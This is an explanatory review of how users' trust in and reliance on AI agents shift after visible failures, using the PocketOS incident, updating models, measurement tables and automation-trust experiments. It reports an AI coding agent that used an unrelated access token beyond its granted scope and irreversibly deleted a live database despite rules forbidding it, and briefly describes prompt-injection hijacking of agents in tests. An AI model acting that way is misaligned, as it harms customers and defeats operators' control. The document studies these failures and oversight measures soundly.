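# How users' trust in AI agents changes after visible failures

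## Delegated agents, trust and visible failures

A delegated agent is an AI system that takes actions on a user's behalf, such as editing files, sending email, running commands on a server or spending money, whereas an ordinary chatbot only gives advice. People now give such agents important work and access to important accounts, and some agents fail in ways that their users or the public can see. Researchers in human-computer interaction, psychology and economics study whether people then stop delegating, check more, or carry on as before. How people should respond is a separate question, because a failure can indicate a large continuing risk or a small one that somebody has since fixed.

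### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026 (the date given in the AI Incident Database), the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the founder, Jer Crane, wrote that the agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a test copy of the system, when it hit a credential mismatch. It searched for another credential and found an access token in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also carried authority over the company's whole account at Railway, which hosted the database. The agent deleted the database with one command in nine seconds, apparently along with the backups.

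On Saturday people arrived at rental counters to pick up cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway's chief executive then stepped in, and the company recovered the data within 30 minutes, Leib (2026) reported for ABC News in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*. Railway had held off-site disaster backups all along. According to Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's own account of the incident, the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable. Customers' deletions through the web dashboard already waited 48 hours before taking effect, but deletions through the programming interface ran immediately, with no undo option. Railway has since added the same delay to the programming interface.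 Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reported no comparable statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether customers could create narrower tokens, which determines whether a careful customer could have limited the damage or only Railway could. Crane wrote that every Railway token was in effect all-powerful and that customers had asked for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, but that the screen for creating them did not make the choice obvious.

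Crane told ABC News that he was "still extremely bullish on AI" and would use it every day, but added, "I thought we were protected." By then his post had drawn more than 6.8 million views. Railway's repair closed one route to permanent deletion on its own service, so it does not protect people who run the same agent with a different hosting company. Nobody has publicly described a change in how the agent handles a credential error, and other people presumably still have powerful tokens stored in files on their machines. However, one deletion among an unknown number of uneventful sessions is weak evidence of how often agents cause such deletions.

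### Acting before the user sees the result

Someone who takes advice from a chatbot reads the answer and then decides what to do, so a wrong answer does no damage until that person acts on it. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, define delegation as the transfer of authority to carry out a task. They point out that this also gives the agent discretion, since a request such as "fix this code" leaves it to choose the steps. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) also distinguishes delegating a whole task from taking advice. Users can check advice before acting on it, but they may only be able to check an agent's work after it has acted, when the only remaining option is to undo the action.

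Sometimes that option is missing too. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) coded 695 incidents from two public repositories by how much the system did between one point of human involvement and the next. In 60 of them, somebody could see the failure but had no useful chance to stop it, and 54 of those 60, including PocketOS, involved an agent working largely on its own. These counts cover reported incidents, and Wang and colleagues draw no conclusion from them about how often such failures happen. Their comparison of the cases is more informative than the counts. A company can in principle correct or retract a false statement, but an action may destroy what is needed to reverse it, as when an agent's command bypasses the recycle bin. The action may also harm people who never used the agent, like the customers at the rental counters.

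Wang and colleagues argue that what a user can see, stop and undo depends not only on the model but also on the configuration, including which permissions the agent holds, when it must ask for approval, and what the surrounding systems allow. The PocketOS deletion fits this argument well, because it would have been reversible for two days if it had been made through Railway's dashboard.

In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students complete five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, and rate each on scales from 1 to 5. When the task was to draft and send an email to a professor, trust was lowest, at 3.10, and the wish for the agent to ask first was highest, at 4.65. Checking which file to submit for a grade carried higher stakes but did not produce the same response. Pochampally and colleagues attribute the gap to the email being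 irreversible and visible to an outsider. That is plausible, but the email was the only task in which the agent sent anything to anyone, so the study cannot separate these features from other particulars of emailing a professor. The students also regretted actions that the agent took without a preview, even where they rated the output a success. Users may therefore consider an action a failure if the agent did not get permission, even when the result is fine.

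### Trust, reliance, calibration and oversight

Trust is a user's belief that the agent will do the task as intended, and researchers usually measure it by asking users. Reliance is how much work the user gives the agent, what permissions they grant it and how little they check. This distinction between attitude and behaviour is standard in the field, and *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) credits it to the automation researchers Lee and See. But *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a survey of economic experiments, uses "trust in AI" to mean reliance, so two studies of "trust after failure" may have measured different things.

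Calibration is how well a user's trust in an agent, or reliance on it, matches how often the agent fails and how serious those failures are. Recalibration is a change in trust or reliance, after new evidence, that improves the match.

A user can trust an agent less after a visible failure and still rely on it just as much. Suppose a bookkeeper lets an agent pay 200 invoices a month and thinks it gets 99 in 100 right. One month it pays a supplier twice, and she lowers her estimate to 90 in 100. But the end of the month is close and nobody else can do the work, so she still gives the agent all 200 invoices, with the same access to the bank account and no added checks.

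Whether she is right to keep using the agent depends on how often it errs and what the errors cost. Suppose each error costs $50 to fix, and paying the month's invoices by hand would cost $600 in staff time. If the agent's true error rate is 1 in 100, she can expect two errors a month, costing $100. She is right to keep using it, but her trust has dropped too far. If the true rate is 1 in 10, she can expect 20 errors, costing $1,000. Her new belief is then accurate, but she relies on the agent too much. (A rare error that emptied the account would change this calculation.) Her behaviour is the same in both cases, which is why Irlenbusch insists that nobody can infer whether trust is well calibrated from use alone.

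Real users can distrust an AI system and still rely on it. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, interviewed eight graduate students who doubted AI explanations but used them heavily anyway, because the system was available at night and nobody would judge them for asking. One said, "I use it way more than I probably should." Eight interviews about study help cannot establish how common this pattern is, or whether it holds when money or files are at stake. They do show that reliance responds to convenience and to the available alternatives, and a failure may change neither. Crane's remarks look similar, but an interview doesn't show what permissions he now grants or what checks he now makes, which are also part of reliance.

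Researchers define good reliance on advice fairly precisely. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments and adopts a definition in which people rely appropriately if they can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. Following wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance. This definition is harder to apply to agents. A user who sees the result only afterwards cannot accept the good actions and refuse the bad ones, so they must decide in advance which kinds of task to delegate and with what permissions and checks.

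Those checks are oversight, which means reviewing an agent's plans, actions or results with the power to stop or undo them. Many agents offer auto-approval, a setting that lets them act without asking before each step. Written rules are weaker than oversight. Crane reports that his agent ran a destructive command unasked, although both Cursor's built-in instructions and his own project rules prohibited it. He concluded that such prompts are "advisory, not enforcing", which matches Wang and colleagues' reading of other incidents. They add that people can come to approve actions without reviewing them, so having an approval step does not prove that anyone is checking the agent's work.

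### Failures people suffer, read about or never notice

A visible failure is one that the user notices or hears about, even if it happened to someone else. People who experience a failure have different evidence from people who read about it. Crane, who experienced one, knows which token the agent found and what rules it had. A reader gets a summary, which is sometimes wrong. The ABC News story, for example, described Cursor as Railway's product, which would lead a reader to blame or avoid the wrong company.

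Experience also seems to change how serious a failure looks. Mittal and colleagues showed 73 frequent users of agents short scenarios drawn from real complaints, covering 23 kinds of failure, and collected 365 ratings. On five-point scales, people who had experienced a given kind of failure rated it 0.60 points less serious than people who thought it plausible but had never experienced it, and they were 0.87 points more willing to delegate again. Mittal and colleagues connect this to a known pattern in risky choice, in which people weigh a risk more heavily when they learn of it from a description than from experience. The sample may also explain the difference, because everyone in it still used agents often, which excluded people who had given them up after a serious failure.

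Many failures go unnoticed. Across the 23 kinds, participants expected the failures they judged most serious to be the hardest to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61), though nobody tested whether they would actually miss them. In 152 of Wang and colleagues' 695 cases, an error went unnoticed until it had affected later actions or other people, and a public record can only include failures that somebody eventually found. Users also forget failures. When Mittal and colleagues first asked for a personal example, unprompted, only 36 of the 73 participants described a specific failure of delegation. A user's own count of failures is therefore likely to be too low, so a month in which they recall none is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

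### What the evidence can show

Three bodies of evidence bear on what people do after a failure. The first consists of experiments on automation and AI. Experimenters can make a system fail for some participants and not others, which isolates the effect of the failure. Irlenbusch rates laboratory and online studies highly for identifying mechanisms but is more doubtful that their results hold elsewhere. Field experiments come closer to real behaviour, but their results depend on the particular organisation and task. Most of this work also concerns advice rather than delegation, so a human still makes the decision. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* describes an exception, in which 248 participants used an agent for tasks such as booking flights and making payments. Even so, a participant who can lose a small bonus has less at stake than Crane.

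The second body of evidence comes from agents in actual use. Usage logs can show whether people tighten permissions or interrupt more often after an error, but they seldom show why, and users who leave no longer appear in the logs. Complaints and incident reports give reasons, but only from people who chose to write. Mittal and colleagues searched 163,487 Reddit posts and found 4,367 that described a delegation failure, but they do not treat this as a rate. Neither the Reddit data nor incident databases include the number of tasks that went well.

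The third body of evidence comes from the aftermath of failures at financial platforms, especially custodial exchanges, which are crypto trading companies that hold customers' coins and the keys that control them.

### Why compare agents with exchanges

The customer of a custodial exchange resembles the user of an agent in some respects. Both hand over control of something valuable to a system they cannot inspect, and both judge it mainly by whether anything has gone wrong so far. An exchange customer sees a balance but cannot check how the company guards its keys. Exchange failures can also be dated, and the losses are real money. Customers can respond by withdrawing their funds, so outsiders can use public ledgers to partly observe how reliance changes. Some exchanges repaid customers after a theft and reopened, which raises the question of whether people came back because the system was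 safer or because they had their money. Railway's quick recovery of the PocketOS data raises the same question.

The comparison is imperfect in several ways. Many exchange losses come from theft by outsiders, who target the largest holdings and adapt to defences, whereas the agent at PocketOS had no adversary. A firm learns something different from blocking a thief than from fixing a bug. Attackers can target agents too, however. Wang and colleagues include a trading agent that lost about $106,200 in cryptocurrency after an intruder fed it deceptive prompts.

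Runs are the more serious problem with comparing exchange customers to agent users. When an exchange may not have enough reserves to pay everyone, as at FTX in November 2022, even customers who think it is probably sound have reason to withdraw before others do. Withdrawals can therefore greatly overstate how much trust customers have lost. Users of a coding agent don't face this pressure, because the agent works no worse for them when others leave. Agent users also have finer controls. They can keep delegating but narrow the agent's permissions or require approval before deletions, while exchange customers mostly choose how much to leave on deposit.

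For these reasons, how much customers withdraw after an exchange is hacked is a poor guide to how far an agent user should cut back. The exchange record is more useful for the narrower question of how customers behave when a company has repaid their losses but they still cannot tell whether it has fixed the cause.

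## How far one failure should lower reliance, and how to measure the change

To judge whether a user overreacted to a failure, we need to estimate how much a sensible user would have reacted. The usual benchmark is Beta-Bernoulli updating, which applies Bayes' rule to events that either happen or don't. It combines the user's earlier beliefs about the agent with what the user has seen since.

### Updating the failure rate

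The earlier belief has two parts. One is a prior rate, p0, which is the user's first guess at how often the agent fails. The other is a prior strength, S, which expresses how firmly they hold that guess as a number of tasks. If p0 is 1% and S is 100, the guess carries as much weight as having watched 100 tasks and seen one fail. The user then adds real experience to these imaginary tasks. After f failures in n tasks:

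posterior failure rate = (S·p0 + f) / (S + n)

The numerator counts failures, imaginary and real, and the denominator counts tasks. (Formally, the user's uncertainty about the true rate follows a Beta distribution with parameters S·p0 and S·(1 − p0), and the formula gives its mean after the new evidence.)

Suppose a user with p0 = 1% and S = 100 sees 200 tasks go well. The estimate is then 1/300, or 0.33%. If the next task fails, the estimate nearly doubles to 2/301, or 0.66%. It is still below the 1% that the user assumed at the start, because the estimate includes the 200 successful tasks.

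A second user has the same 1% guess but S = 10. After 200 clean tasks, this user's estimate is 0.1/210, or about 0.05%, because a weakly held guess soon gives way to a good record. The failure raises it to 1.1/211, or 0.52%, eleven times as high. Both users have seen the same events and updated correctly, and their estimates rose by similar amounts, 0.33 and 0.47 percentage points. But if somebody asked them how much riskier the agent now seemed, the first user would say twice as risky and the second would say eleven times, and the second user's answer would look like panic.

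When failures are rare, a failure should also move the estimate far more than a success does. For the first user, one more clean task would have lowered the estimate from 1/300 to 1/301, and the failure raised it by 299 times as much. So trust that builds slowly and drops suddenly is not in itself a sign of bias. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020) uses the same distribution to predict how much a person will trust a robot, but gives successes and failures separate weights. In the benchmark both weights are one, so a person overreacts to a failure only if they give it a weight above one.

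Researchers can find out a user's S by asking about an imagined failure. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, asked participants how accurate they thought an AI was, and then what they would think if its next answer were right, or wrong. In terms of failure rates, if the user's estimate before any experience is p0 and would become p1 after one failure, then S = (1 − p1)/(p1 − p0). Someone who would go from 1% to 2% has an S of about 100, and someone who would go from 1% to 10% has an S of 10. Some people give answers that no S can fit, such as a belief that improves after an error, so Biswas and colleagues fixed rules in advance for handling them. (Their 240 participants went on to move about half as far as the formula implied.)

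### From a failure rate to a decision

Whether a doubled failure rate matters depends on how much money is at stake. Suppose each task is worth $25 to the user and a failure costs $5,000. A check costs $15 in staff time and catches 80% of failures before they do any damage. Not delegating earns nothing. If the failure rate is p, delegating without checks earns an average of 25 − 5,000p dollars per task. Delegating with checks earns 10 − 1,000p, because the user pays for the check and a fifth of failures still get through.

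| | S = 100, before the failure | S = 100, after | S = 10, before | S = 10, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated failure rate | 0.33% | 0.66% | 0.05% | 0.52% |
| Delegate unchecked | $8.33 | −$8.22 | $22.62 | −$1.07 |
| Delegate and check | $6.67 | $3.36 | $9.52 | $4.79 |
| Do not delegate | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the failure, both users do best by delegating without checks. Afterwards, unchecked delegation loses money but checked delegation still earns some, so both should keep delegating and start checking. They can disagree widely about how alarming the failure was and still agree about what to do, because checking is the best choice for any failure rate between 0.375% and 1%, and the failure moved both their estimates into that range.

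By the same arithmetic, either user can stop checking once the estimated failure rate falls below 0.375%, which would take 233 more tasks without a failure for the first user and 83 for the second. If the next task also failed, checked delegation would earn either user less than ten cents a task, and after a third failure in a row it would be right to stop delegating.

All this depends on the check being good. After the failure, the first user's $15 check is worth having only if it catches at least 70% of failures, and there is reason to doubt that ordinary approval prompts come close. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions where one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. At that rate, the first user would lose $3.70 a task even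 if answering the prompts cost nothing, and so should stop using the agent or find a better check. The testers had less reason to be careful because they were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic published the result to support replacing prompts with an automated classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Spending $15 worth of time reading an agent's work also differs from clicking "approve" in the middle of a task. Still, a user who has started checking after a failure may have changed very little.

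Narrowing the agent's permissions can work better than checking its work, since it reduces the loss from a failure. If the first user could cap that loss at $1,000 without making the agent less useful, delegating without checking would earn the user $18.36 a task even after the failure. Repayment would also lower the user's own loss, but it wouldn't reduce the total damage or the failure rate.

### What the formula leaves out

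The formula gives every failure the same weight. Anthropic graded the harm in Claude Code sessions on a scale from 0 to 10, where 0 is a reversible action such as overwriting a scratch file, 7 is deleting rows from a live database, and 10 is irreversible harm to a whole company. A user could likewise count each kind of failure separately, multiply each rate by the harm that kind of failure does, and add up the results. But sorting failures by the damage they did can mislead. Suppose an agent finds a credential that nobody gave it and uses it to overwrite a scratch file. The harm is trivial, but the PocketOS agent also used a credential that nobody gave it, and that one was more powerful, so the event is evidence about serious failures too.

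The formula also assumes that tasks are independent and equally likely to fail. A user learns little about how an agent handles credential errors from 200 clean tasks if none of them involved one. Reports from other users may not be independent either, because ten people may have hit the same bug. Repeated tests have the same problem. Trajectory Labs, a firm that Anthropic commissioned, tried to hijack coding agents with malicious instructions in 72 scenarios, ten times each. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex with automatic review, 42 of the 720 attempts (5.83%) succeeded. Those could be one success each in 42 scenarios, or they could come from as few as five scenarios where the attack works most of the time. In the second case, a user's risk would be much lower than 5.83% if they never encountered those five situations, and much higher if they encountered them daily.

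Finally, the agent changes. OpenAI released a new version of that automatic reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the comparison, and Anthropic notes in a footnote that the results could now be different. One way to handle an update is to give the old evidence, both imaginary and real, less weight before adding anything new. Suppose the first user, with an estimate of 1/300, decides that only half of the record carries over to a new model. The estimate is still 0.33%, but it now rests on 150 tasks, and a failure would raise it to 1.5/151, or 0.99%, so checking would be barely worthwhile. If only a tenth carried over, the failure would raise the estimate to 3.5% and the user should quit. I know of no principled way to choose the fraction in advance, and in this example it matters more than the failure. If the vendor repairs the agent after a failure, that failure may be the part of the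 record that no longer applies.

### What to measure

The benchmark shows how much a user should change their reliance after a failure. Finding out how much users actually change it takes several measures, because each can shift for reasons unrelated to the failure.

| Measure | What to record | What else can move it |
|---|---|---|
| Trust questionnaire | Answers to the same few questions before and after | Who bothers to answer |
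| Delegation rate | Share of suitable tasks that the user gives the agent | Deadlines, lack of an alternative |
| Permission scope | Files, accounts and spending the agent can reach, and standing rules that allow actions | Employer policy, old rules nobody removed |
| Auto-approval | Share of sessions that run without prompts | Default settings, tiredness with prompts |
| Interruptions | Share of the agent's turns that the user stops | Harder tasks, a slow agent |
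| Rejections | Share of plans, and separately of single actions, that the user refuses | An agent that retries by another route |
| Time spent checking | Minutes per task on results, and separately on actions | Longer or less familiar output |
| Withdrawals | Closed accounts, revoked access, money taken out | A better competitor, a new job, a run |

*Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) sorts measures of trust into self-report, behavioural and physiological. Everything in the table except the questionnaire is behavioural. The most widely used questionnaire is the Trust in Automation Scale, which has 12 statements such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am confident in the system". McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* by having participants read short descriptions of AI systems that had served them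 well or badly. An assistant that had found a good phone plan scored 5.03 out of 7 on average, and one that had recommended a plan with poor reception scored 3.38.

Twelve questions are too many to ask after every task, so McGrath and colleagues also validated a version with three. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) words them as "I could trust the AI tool", "I was confident in the AI tool" and "The AI tool was reliable". Scores on both versions predict whether people intend to rely on a system, which is weaker than predicting whether they actually rely on it. After a failure, researchers most want to know how intended and actual reliance differ.

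Auto-approval is hard to interpret as a measure of reliance on an agent, though it may look like the most direct one. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that auto-approval contributed to 80 of the 290 reports it examined. Users had accepted the risk because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against reading repeated clicks on "allow" as a wish to have the system decide. Defaults also affect how often actions are auto-approved. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began starting new Claude Code sessions on several plans in auto mode, where a classifier reviews each action and the user usually doesn't. Measured auto-approval must have jumped that month even if nobody's trust had changed.

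Measures of trust can also appear to contradict each other. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new Claude Code users let the agent run with full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%, which suggests that trust grows with experience. Yet experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns against 5% for new users, which suggests the opposite. Anthropic thinks that people move from approving every step to watching and stepping in, though it accepts that experienced users may simply take on harder tasks. Users' reasons for interrupting don't show whether they trusted the agent less. The most common reason, at 32% of interruptions, was to supply missing context or a correction, and another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

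Rejections are more informative if researchers separate them by type. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users refuse 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval. Prompts would dominate a combined figure and hide any change in how carefully people read plans. Time spent checking also needs to be separated by what is being checked. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that developers have to check both the code and the actions the agent took while writing it, and the effects of those actions may never appear in the code. Someone who reads every line of code after an incident like the one at PocketOS is spending more time checking without reviewing the kind of action that went wrong.

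Overall delegation rates also don't show whether people cut back on the right tasks. After a failure, one user may delegate a fifth less of everything while another stops delegating only the kind of task that failed, yet their overall rates could be identical. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, address the equivalent problem for advice by having people classify images first without AI advice and later with it. This lets them count how often people abandon their own answer for the AI's, which the rate of agreement alone does not show. They also use signal detection theory to measure people's ability to tell good advice from bad separately from their general readiness to accept advice. The nearest equivalent for agents is to record delegation, permissions and checks for each kind of task, and to compare them with the choice that the benchmark favours for that kind.

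### Comparing before and after

To estimate what a failure changed, a researcher needs to know what users would have done without it. The usual approach is to find similar users who had no failure and compare the change in the two groups. This is called difference-in-differences:

effect = (affected users after − before) − (comparison users after − before)

Suppose affected users auto-approved 30% of their sessions in the month before a failure and 33% in the month after. Over the same two months, comparison users went from 30% to 38%, because people tend to auto-approve more as they gain experience. The estimated effect of the failure is therefore 3 − 8 = −5 percentage points. Looking only at the affected users would miss this effect, because their rate rose.

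Anthropic reports that the share of GitHub projects with active coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025, so almost any raw count of usage will rise after almost any incident. Comparing users who had a failure with users who did not removes this growth only if both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* calls the parallel trends assumption. But people who delegate more tasks have more failures, and they probably also differ in experience. Comparison users should therefore match affected users in experience, workload, type of task and subscription plan. The plan matters because the August change to Claude Code's defaults did not apply to enterprise customers at first. The change also did not affect users who had pinned their own setting, which people might be especially likely to do after a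 bad experience.

Researchers often test the assumption by checking that the two groups moved together beforehand. Passing this test provides little reassurance if the earlier period is short, because random noise can hide a real difference in trend. In *Beyond the Illusion of Power*, Ghose Chowdhury (2026) simulated millions of datasets and found that such designs also miss real effects more often than researchers plan for. For a study with 500 users and an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, the textbook calculation gave a 92% chance of detecting the effect. That chance fell to 59% when the simulation accounted for correlation between each user's results over time and for 30% of observations going missing. So a study of a few hundred users that finds no change after a failure does not show that people carried on as before.

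Missing users are a worse problem when they left because of the failure. If 100 affected users each delegate ten tasks a week, and 20 quit after the failure while the rest continue as before, delegation falls by a fifth. An analysis of only the users who appear in the logs both before and after would find no change. *Difference-in-Differences with Sample Selection* (2024) proves that comparing only people observed in both periods gives a biased answer for the whole group. In Ghose Chowdhury's simulations, the estimated effect was about 0.05 standard deviations too small when affected users tended to leave after bad outcomes, and a better power calculation could not correct this bias.

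Researchers can record delegation as zero for users who quit, since they no longer delegate anything to this agent. For questionnaires, researchers need to follow up with the people who left or, if they can't, calculate bounds on the average. Suppose 80 of 100 users remain and rate their trust at 5 out of 7 on average. Reporting 5 for the whole group would be misleading because it leaves out the 20 who quit. The average for all 100 lies somewhere between 4.2, if everyone who quit would have answered 1, and 5.4, if they would all have answered 7.

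Measuring only stated trust or only behaviour can give misleading results even when nobody leaves. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, reviewed six studies. Only one deliberately introduced AI errors, and in that study reliance fell less than trust ratings did. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that people's ratings often reflected an adviser's quality when their reliance did not. Ratings can also be misleading, as when Peters and Scharlau made their AI's advice worse partway through the experiment and participants afterwards said they trusted it more.

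Widely publicised failures are the hardest to study this way, because the comparison users have heard about them too. Millions of people saw Crane's post about PocketOS. A researcher could still compare Railway's customers with people who run the same agent on another host, but this would measure only the extra effect of using Railway. If the story made both groups equally cautious, the estimate would be zero.

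## What experiments show people do after an automated system errs

Laboratory experiments avoid most of these problems because the experimenter decides who sees a failure, and nobody else hears about it. In the oldest experiments, the automation acted on its own, as a delegated agent does.

### Faults in a simulated milk plant

In the 1980s and 1990s, Muir, Lee and Moray had people run a simulated milk pasteurisation plant whose pumps they could work by hand or leave to an automatic controller. Muir and Moray's *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996) reports two of these experiments. Any sign of incompetence in the automation significantly lowered operators' trust, even if it didn't affect the plant's performance. Distrust of one function spread to another function of the same component, but not to other components. Operators used the automation they trusted and switched to manual control where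 they distrusted it. They also monitored trusted automation less, so they were presumably less likely to notice if it failed.

Lee and Moray (1992) tracked trust over time in the same kind of plant. Trust was lowest when a fault first appeared, then partly recovered while the fault continued, according to *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (Jieun Lee, 2020). *Trust in Automation*, a review by Lee and See (2004), explains that trust falls under a lasting fault until operators understand the fault and learn to accommodate it. So trust can recover even when the machine has not improved. This may be partly sensible, because a fault that operators can predict and work around does less damage than an unfamiliar one.

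In his dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, John Lee (1992) reports that the effects of both brief and continuous faults were spread over several trials. He could account for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variance in the use of three automatic controllers, but only with a model that combined operators' trust, their confidence in their own manual control, and their individual biases. An operator who distrusts a pump's automatic controller may still leave it on if they expect to do worse by hand.

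Part of the account built on these older experiments has not held up. Muir and Moray had found that people first trust a machine on faith and only later because it is dependable and predictable. *Revisiting human-machine trust* (Lee, Yamani and colleagues, 2021) repeated their procedure with undergraduates and found that dependability was the best predictor of trust. FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists this as a failed replication. The finding that trust drops after a fault has better support. Jieun Lee's thesis, which includes an experiment in which 12 male students ran a version of the plant, concludes that a fault lowers trust and that fault-free experience restores it. It also cites driving-simulator studies in which trust recovered fully, unlike in Lee and Moray's plant.

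### People who carried on

Other early experiments measured use of the automation and found much less change. MITRE (2021) describes one by Riley, in which undergraduates classified characters as letters or numbers while keeping a marker on a target. They could hand the classifying to an automated system that was right either 50% or 90% of the time. Only 35% used the system under normal conditions and 50% when the workload was high, but the proportion did not fall after the system failed. In Riley's follow-up with pilots, a third kept using the automation the whole time it was failing.

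*How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar result from Parasuraman and colleagues, whose participants still relied on an automated engine monitor after a simulated catastrophic failure. Continued reliance is not necessarily a mistake, because someone doing two jobs at once may be better off with a poor assistant than with none. That would also explain why Riley's students used the system more when they were busy.

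In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, by Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), a robot guided each of 26 participants to a meeting room, navigating badly for half of them. Minutes later, the researchers set off a fire alarm and filled the corridor with artificial smoke. All 26 participants followed the robot, including those who had seen it navigate badly, although they could have left by the door they came in through. The sample was small, and some participants may have assumed that a robot in a university building would be competent in an emergency or that the experimenters would not put them in danger. Even so, the experiment shows that a recent failure can have no visible effect on reliance when people are in a hurry and the system offers guidance.

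### Algorithm aversion

Research on forecasting and detection aids suggested that people give up on machines too easily. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006), in *Automation Failures on Tasks Easily Performed by Operators Undermine Trust in Automated Aids*, had participants search for targets with an automated aid. The aid missed easy-to-see targets for some participants and only difficult ones for others. Participants who had seen the easy misses trusted the aid less, disagreed with it more on the difficult trials, where they most needed help, and performed worse overall.

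Their inference would be reasonable about a person, since somebody who misses an obvious target will probably miss a faint one too. But the tasks that are hard for machines are not necessarily the ones that are hard for people. An agent that gets the date wrong in an email may still be good at reconciling accounts.

The term "algorithm aversion" comes from *Algorithm Aversion: People Erroneously Avoid Algorithms After Seeing Them Err* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In five experiments, participants chose whether a statistical model's forecasts or a human's would determine their bonus. One task was to use MBA students' applications to predict how well they would do. Some participants first watched the model make forecasts, which were imperfect but better than the human's. They were then less likely to choose the model than participants who had not seen it perform, even if they had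 watched it beat the human.

This result shows that users chose the worse forecaster. People often cite it as evidence that users overreact to errors, but it doesn't show that they changed their beliefs by more than the evidence justified. Someone who expected a computer model to be nearly perfect should lower their estimate of its accuracy a lot after seeing a few forecasts that are well off. The users' mistake was failing to compare the model with the alternative, which was worse.

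A later study limits how far the result generalises. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) reported in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts. How far they could adjust them made little difference, so people seem to have wanted some control rather than a lot. This is a concern for anyone designing approval prompts for agents, because a prompt may bring users back after a failure by making them feel in control, even if, like the testers in Anthropic's study, they rarely refuse anything dangerous.

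People often prefer algorithms to begin with. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people gave advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. These participants had mostly not seen the algorithm make mistakes, so the result is compatible with people losing trust after an error. They may start out with high expectations of algorithms and be disappointed when they see one err.

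### When the error comes and how bad it is

Freel and colleagues tested whether the damage to trust depends on when an error happens and how serious it is. They divided 364 people among 16 versions of a task, about 23 per version. Each participant played either a military operator looking for security risks or a social media moderator protecting children from harmful images, and watched an AI classifier label 14 images. The classifier either made no mistakes or flagged one harmless image as dangerous, either first, last or at a random point. A separate group of 117 people had rated how severe each possible mistake would be. After the last image, participants rated their trust in the classifier from 1 to 5.

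Trust averaged 3.03 in the high-severity versions and 3.27 in the low-severity ones. Both averages include people who saw no error, so the gap between them probably understates how much severity matters. One participant said of the classifier, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." Trust was lowest, at 2.72, when a severe error came last, compared with 3.35 when a minor error came last.

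In the military role, people who saw a severe error at the end trusted the classifier 0.85 points less than people who saw no error. In the social media role, the gap was 0.55 points and not statistically significant. Freel and colleagues conclude that people forgive less when the stakes are high. That may be right, but their overall analysis found no significant effect of the role, and a gap of 0.55 points in groups this small could easily be real. The combined effect of timing and severity is also in some doubt, because it weakened (p = 0.08) when they excluded the people who saw no error.

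Under the updating formula, one failure in 14 images gives the same estimated failure rate whether it comes first or last. A late error would justify lower trust if it suggested that the classifier was getting worse, but one error is poor evidence of that. Part of the timing effect may also come from when Freel and colleagues asked the question. People who saw the error first had since seen 13 correct answers, and one of them described going "from bad AI tool to surprisingly really good AI tool". A company that surveys its users the day after an incident is likely to record a larger loss of trust than it would a month later.

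Users have good reason to delegate less when a system's errors are more harmful, even if they are no more frequent. A single question about trust can't show whether participants expected the classifier to err more often or only expected its errors to be worse. The experiment also did not measure reliance, and it covered only false alarms, so it doesn't show how people react when a system misses a real threat.

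### Updating by half, and across tasks

Few experiments compare people's reactions with what the evidence justified. Biswas and colleagues did so with 240 people, who were each given ten questions on each of three tasks, grammar, travel planning and images, in varying task order. A scripted AI was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on images. For each question, participants either accepted the AI's answer without seeing it or gave their own. They then saw the AI's answer and the correct one, and estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time.

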